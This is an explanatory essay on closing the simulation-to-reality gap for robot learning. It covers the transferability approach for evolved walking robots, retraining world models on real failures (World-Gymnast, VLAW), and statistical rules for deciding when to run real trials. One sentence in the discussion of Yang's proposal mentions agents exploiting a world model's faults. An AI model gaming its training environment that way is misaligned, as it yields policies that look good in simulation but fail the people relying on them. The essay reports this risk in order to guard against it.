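The transferability approach, which Sylvain Koos, Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Stéphane Doncieux developed for evolved robots, uses real trials to find out which behaviours the simulator gets right. Their 2013 paper *Crossing the Reality Gap* explains it with a four-legged robot whose walk depended on two numbers. It was scored on the distance it covered in 10 seconds. On average, the best walk found in simulation covered 1,294 mm in the simulator but only 411 mm on the real robot, mostly because the simulator handled slipping feet badly.

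Only two numbers varied, so the researchers could map the whole range of walks, using 5,500 trials on the robot and 5,500 in simulation. The simulated map had four peaks, while the real one had a single important peak, which overlapped with part of one simulated peak. Many walks still covered more than 900 mm on both maps, so the simulator was good enough to find a decent walk if the search stayed in the right region.

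Nobody could afford 5,500 trials for a normal design problem, so the method estimates the right region from about ten. It works like this:

1. The program tries a few walks on the robot and measures how far each real path differs from the simulated one.
2. It fits a function that predicts this mismatch from the simulated distance, the average height of the robot's body and its final heading.
3. An evolutionary search looks for walks with a high simulated score and a low predicted mismatch.
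4. Every 20 generations, the robot tries the walk that differs most from the rest of the population, and the program updates its predictions.
5. At the end, the program picks the highest-scoring walk whose predicted match is above a chosen threshold.

The selected walks covered similar distances in simulation and reality, and did better on the robot than walks from any other method tested. The other methods included optimising directly on the robot with 20 trials, and improving the best walk from simulation with ten further steps on the robot. *Evolving a Behavioral Repertoire for a Walking Robot* (2013) describes a transferred walk that covered 1.19 m in simulation and 1.09 m in reality.

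Mouret and colleagues argue that learning where a simulator fails is easier than learning to predict the real-world score. A program must learn some mechanics to predict how far a robot will walk, but it may only need to detect that the robot bounces implausibly high to predict that a simulated walk won't transfer to the real robot. Penalties based on disagreement between models also keep a search away from doubtful regions, but the transferability approach can find errors that all the models share, because it compares the simulator with the robot.

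The approach misses good walks that the simulator gets wrong. It didn't find the best possible walk, which covered about 1,500 mm. The task was also easy, with many good solutions. Ten trials would reveal much less about a neural network that controls a hand, which can fail in far more ways.

### Retraining the simulator on its failures

Avoiding the simulator's faults does not correct them. A team with a learned world model can refit it using real trials of the selected policies. Those trials reveal the model's errors that selection favours.

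Yang's proposal to do most training and testing in a world model, with occasional real trials, relies on this kind of repair. As in Sutton's Dyna, the real data would improve both the world model and the agent, but Yang would use one model for many tasks. A robot's failed attempt to hang up a towel could then improve the model's predictions about folding one. Yang would also have the model predict how long each action takes, so that an agent doing machine-learning research could try ideas that take minutes to test before starting a training run that takes days.

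Yang considers two alternatives to learned world models. She thinks scaling up real interaction is too expensive and dangerous, and that agents that solve tasks by reasoning alone have no empirical check on their conclusions. She concludes that learned world models are the only scalable path. The paper doesn't establish that, since automated test cells like the one that ran 500 grasps in ten hours can also scale, at least for short tasks. Yang also lists ways her proposal could fail, including agents exploiting the model's faults, and recommends continual calibration against real records.

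Her group tested part of the proposal on robots. In *World-Gymnast*, Sharma, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained a policy in a video world model, with GPT-4o judging whether each imagined run succeeded. They checked the trained policy in the world model, then ran it on real robots for 50 trials per task.

| Task | Imitation only | Trained in a hand-written simulator | Trained in the world model |
|---|---|---|---|
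| Open a drawer | 40% | 34% | 58% |
| Close a drawer | 62% | 74% | 62% |
| Put an aubergine in a sink | 4% | 32% | 72% |
| Put an aubergine in a basket | 8% | 40% | 78% |

The two aubergine results are too large to be luck. They are more impressive because the hand-written simulator included copies of these exact set-ups, while the world-model training did not include the four tasks. But the table doesn't compare the simulators alone, because the reward also differed. The policy in the hand-written simulator finished tasks so rarely that the researchers had to give it partial credit.

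*VLAW* (Guo, Lee and colleagues, 2026) puts more weight on correcting the world model. The initial model predicts success too often, like others trained mostly on successful demonstrations. The robot attempts tasks such as opening a book and scooping peanuts, and a person marks each attempt as a success or failure. The world model is then trained on these attempts together with the original recordings, so that it retains what it learned from them. The marks also train the program that judges success. The policy then practises in the corrected model, learns to imitate its successful runs there and on the robot, and returns to the real tasks for another round.

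The success rate rose 39.2 percentage points above the original policy's. Guo and colleagues attribute 11.6 points to the simulated runs, which suggests that the real attempts accounted for most of the gain. The simulated runs were still useful because they required no robot time once the world model had been repaired.

The method may not work as smoothly elsewhere. *Do Robotic World Models Really Follow Actions?* (2026) ran into failures when reproducing VLAW, and now discards imagined runs that show too little progress or don't match the robot's commands. *Rollback* (2026) supports the repair step, as it found that updating the world model with real experience matters for steady improvement.

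Each repair changes the simulator's bias, so the team has to measure the bias again on trials it didn't use for the repair. A model may reproduce the 60 grasps it was retrained on and still be wrong about the next 60. If robot time is short, the team can divide its trials into five groups and train five versions of the model, each on four of the groups, then test each version on the group left out.

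### When to stop trusting the simulator

Yang doesn't say how often an agent should return to the real environment. Three warning signs are a better guide than a fixed schedule, because a policy can change a lot in one round of training and hardly at all in the next.

The team should run real trials whenever the selected policy starts doing something new. For example, if every recorded grasp closed the fingers slowly and the new policy snaps them shut, neither the recordings nor the earlier bias measurements cover the new motion. The team should also run real trials when the same policy faces new conditions, such as a kitchen with wet mugs. It is sensible to start with the candidate least like those already tested, as in the transferability approach.

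Growing disagreement between models trained on the same recordings is another reason to stop. The change in disagreement is more informative than its level, because some tasks are always harder to predict. If five models' estimates of the policy's success rate differ by 3 points before an update and by 12 afterwards, the update has probably moved the policy into situations the recordings don't cover. Continued agreement is less informative because these models share blind spots.

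The clearest sign is a score that improves only in simulation. Suppose a round of training raises the simulated success rate from 70% to 85%. The team could run 200 real trials each of the old and new policies, and reject the update if the measured gain is below 7.5 points. If the true gain is either 15 points or zero, this rule will be wrong at most about 5% of the time. Each set of 200 takes about four hours in the automated cell, and paired simulated trials would shorten that somewhat. After a rejection, the team should go back to the last policy that improved on the robot and retrain the world model on the new policy's failures before continuing training.

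All of these checks measure average performance, as Luo and colleagues acknowledge about their own method. A fault that breaks a mug once in 1,000 grasps has only an 18% chance of appearing in 200 trials. If the simulator leaves out the fault, correcting the average won't reveal it.
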